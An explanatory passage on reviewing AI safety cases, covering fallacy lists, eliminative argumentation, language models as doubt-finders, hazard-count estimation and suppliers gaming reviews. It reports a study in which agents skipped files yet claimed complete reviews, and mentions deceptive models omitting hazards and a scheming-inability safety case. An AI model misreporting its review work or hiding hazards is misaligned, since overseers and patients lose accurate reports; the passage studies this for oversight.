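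The study also shows how much one reviewer can miss. In the first case, one reviewer found 15 faults and the other found 18, but only four were the same. All four were of one type, evidence that does not support its claim, and most faults of that type came from one inference that the authors repeated. The reviewers found 13 faults of other types between them, but did not agree on any of these before discussing them. In the Opalinus Clay case, one reviewer found nothing and the other raised three objections, one of which both later withdrew.

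Greenwell and colleagues combined five general lists of fallacies into a list of 33 for safety engineers, in eight groups. Several apply directly to proofs. Oversimplification means relying on a model without showing that it matches the real system. Fallacious composition means inferring that a whole system is safe because its parts are, without considering how the parts interact. Equivocation means using one word in two senses. For example, "robust" can mean that a label is stable in one place and that a vehicle is safe in another.

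The researchers judged only the form of the arguments, not whether the systems were safe, so the study doesn't show that removing the faults would have prevented accidents. They planned controlled trials to find out whether the list helps reviewers, but the paper contains no trial results.

### Listing the reasons for doubt

Another method makes the author of a safety case look for faults before a reviewer does. In eliminative argumentation, an author supports a claim by listing reasons to doubt it and then removing them. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, trace the idea to the philosopher Francis Bacon. They distinguish three kinds of doubt, or defeater. For the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird", they are:

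- a rebutting defeater, which contradicts the conclusion (Tweety is a penguin);
- an undermining defeater, which attacks the evidence (Tweety is really a bat);
- an undercutting defeater, which accepts the evidence but breaks the inference (Tweety is too young to fly).

Their practical example is the claim that the key markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review and a log with no user errors. They list six doubts, for instance that the experts reviewed an old design or that the trial had too few users. Four of these have answers, but the doubts about whether the users and the conditions of use were typical remain. They write the result as 4|6, read "four out of six", and stress that it is neither a fraction nor a probability.

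In this approach, a successful test counts as evidence only when someone states which doubt it removes. The format proof removes the doubt that an order might lack a unit, but the assistant might still misread the request. The count of removed doubts is easy to manipulate, since an author can report 6|6 by listing only doubts with easy answers. Goodenough and colleagues therefore consider the list of remaining doubts more important than the total.

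Goodenough and Weinstock later applied the method to proofs. Suppose an engineer wants to show that a system has property P, and proves Q about a model of the system. Three doubts always arise: the proof may contain a mistake, the model may not match the system, and Q may not mean the same as P.

They illustrate the second doubt with a triangle whose sides A and B measure 3 and 4 and meet at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the third side is exactly 5. For a physical triangle, the engineer wants 99% confidence that the third side is within 0.02 of 5. But each measured side may be off by 0.02 and the angle by one degree, so the real length is

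C = √(A² + B² − 2AB cos θ),

where θ is the angle. With these errors, confidence that C is within 0.02 of 5 drops to 66%. The theorem is as certain as ever, and a third of the time the claim about the real triangle would be false. Few models of AI systems come with error limits like these, so a reviewer can rarely calculate the loss of confidence so neatly.

There is little evidence on how well listing doubts works in practice. BlackBerry QNX, which sells an operating system for safety-critical products, had satisfied its auditors with conventional safety cases six times between 2010 and 2016. It switched to listing doubts for its 2018 certification and reports that this seems to make the safety case more honest. That is the company's opinion of its own work, but the company saw room for improvement in a method its auditors had already accepted.

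### Language models as reviewers

Listing doubts takes time, and people tend to overlook problems in their own arguments. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) accepts that human judgement of safety cases is fallible and prone to confirmation bias. Researchers have therefore asked language models to suggest doubts. The most important figures are the share of real gaps that a model finds (the hit rate) and the share of its suggestions that are false alarms.

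Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) generated 171 doubts about two industrial safety cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. The developers of the safety cases confirmed 25% as reasonable doubts or real errors. Up to 75% may therefore have been false alarms, although the developers were judging their own work and may have rejected some good objections. Even so, reading four doubts to find one that holds up may be a good use of a reviewer's time.

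Figures for the hit rate are less reliable. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works for NASA. In one, a model fully identified more than half of the doubts that people had recorded for 58 statements in a safety case about the collider. Graydon and Lehman point out that the models may have seen such published examples in training, and that these are much smaller than real safety cases. They conclude that no study had shown the method to be effective. They also suggest that researchers compare it with a cheaper alternative, giving human reviewers a checklist of common doubts.

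People and models seem to notice different things. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports a study in which eight practitioners used a model while developing safety cases and added about 32% of its suggestions. Of the doubts raised, about 30% came only from the model and about 23% only from the people.

All these rates depend on human judgement of what counts as a good doubt, and experts disagree about it. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed the scores that two experts had given to the suggestions from the 2024 study. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. It was lowest for how well the cruise-control doubts explained why something was a problem. The experts gave the same score there 56% of the time, and chance alone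 would have produced 57%. The researchers' automatic rater averaged 0.84 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but it learned from the same experts' scores, so it imitates their judgement and cannot show which doubts are correct.

Models disagree with each other too. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected 960 reviews of four safety and security cases from four models. It could not calculate hit or false alarm rates because nobody had published a list of the real faults. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the models' ratings agreed less than chance would predict. One model correctly pointed out that the safety case for a pain-relief pump gave no evidence for its claim that overdoses were prevented, a problem very close to the hospital's. Models also referred to parts of the safety cases that did not exist. All four models are now old, and current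 ones may do better.

Newer models have a different weakness. They may not read everything they are asked to review. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 recent models to review sets of files, including a collection of mathematical proofs to be checked before approval. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, although all the files would have fitted into its working memory. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, it either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

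Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless here, because an imaginary doubt makes engineers too cautious rather than overconfident. This holds only for the doubts a model raises. If it misses others, a hospital manager who sees a list of 30 doubts may still assume that it covered the whole safety case. The hospital should therefore check the log of which files the agent opened instead of relying on the agent's summary.

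### Hazards that reviewers cannot foresee

Reviewers can run five of the seven tests even if the system is far more capable than they are. The other two, the hazard list and the harmful system that passes, are harder because someone has to imagine how things could go wrong. If the hospital's assistant starts recommending unfamiliar drug combinations, the pharmacists may not be able to predict how they could hurt a patient.

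The hospital can still list harms such as kidney failure, a dangerous heart rhythm and an unexpected death. These are bad outcomes whatever caused them, and the hospital can count them without understanding the assistant's reasoning. A list of outcomes is weaker than a list of causes because the hospital will detect some problems only after they have hurt someone, which is too late for a rare and catastrophic harm.

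Comparing independent lists gives a rough idea of what is missing. If one team lists n₁ hazards, another lists n₂, and m are on both lists, biologists' usual method for estimating animal populations puts the total at

n₁ × n₂ / m.

If two teams list 20 and 15 hazards and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two are missing. If only four hazards appear on both lists, the estimate is 75 and the teams have found 31. The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. This isn't true of hazards that neither team could imagine, so the true number is probably higher, and for a very capable system it could be much higher.

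Another AI model could suggest further hazards for people to judge. It should preferably come from a different developer, because a deceptive model might leave hazards off the list. Models trained on similar data may also overlook the same hazards. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* adds that a hazard list can go out of date quickly. DeepMind's argument relied on its model lacking certain abilities, while the company was working to improve several of the skills behind them. The paper says such a safety case should state which observations would invalidate it.

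### Authors who write for the tests

Suppliers that know the tests will prepare for them. They can hire a friendly consultant to write the hazard list, put convenient dates on documents and invent a few properties that they claim to have dropped for respectable reasons. A language model could produce this paperwork in an afternoon. The list of fallacies offers little protection, because Greenwell and colleagues assumed that authors do not try to deceive and left out fallacies that involve deliberate deception.

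Some preparation by suppliers is welcome. Narrowing a claim until it matches the theorem makes the safety case more accurate, whatever the motive, and looking for a property that would have prevented more past overdoses may lead to a safer product.

Developers can most easily manipulate the tests that rely on material they supply, which are those using the history and the dropped properties. The tests using the hazard list, the harmful system and the past incidents are harder to manipulate because the reviewer supplies the material. Penalising developers for what they disclose would make manipulation easier by giving them a reason to disclose less. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case worried that public criticism might discourage companies from publishing such documents, and a supplier that loses a contract over a list of failed proofs is unlikely to write another.

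Reviewers can also keep some of their material secret. A hospital could give suppliers half of its incident reports and hold back the rest. If a property would have prevented 30% of the incidents that the supplier saw but only 5% of the others, the supplier has probably fitted the property to the reports it was given, and 5% is the better estimate of the share of incidents the property will prevent on the wards.
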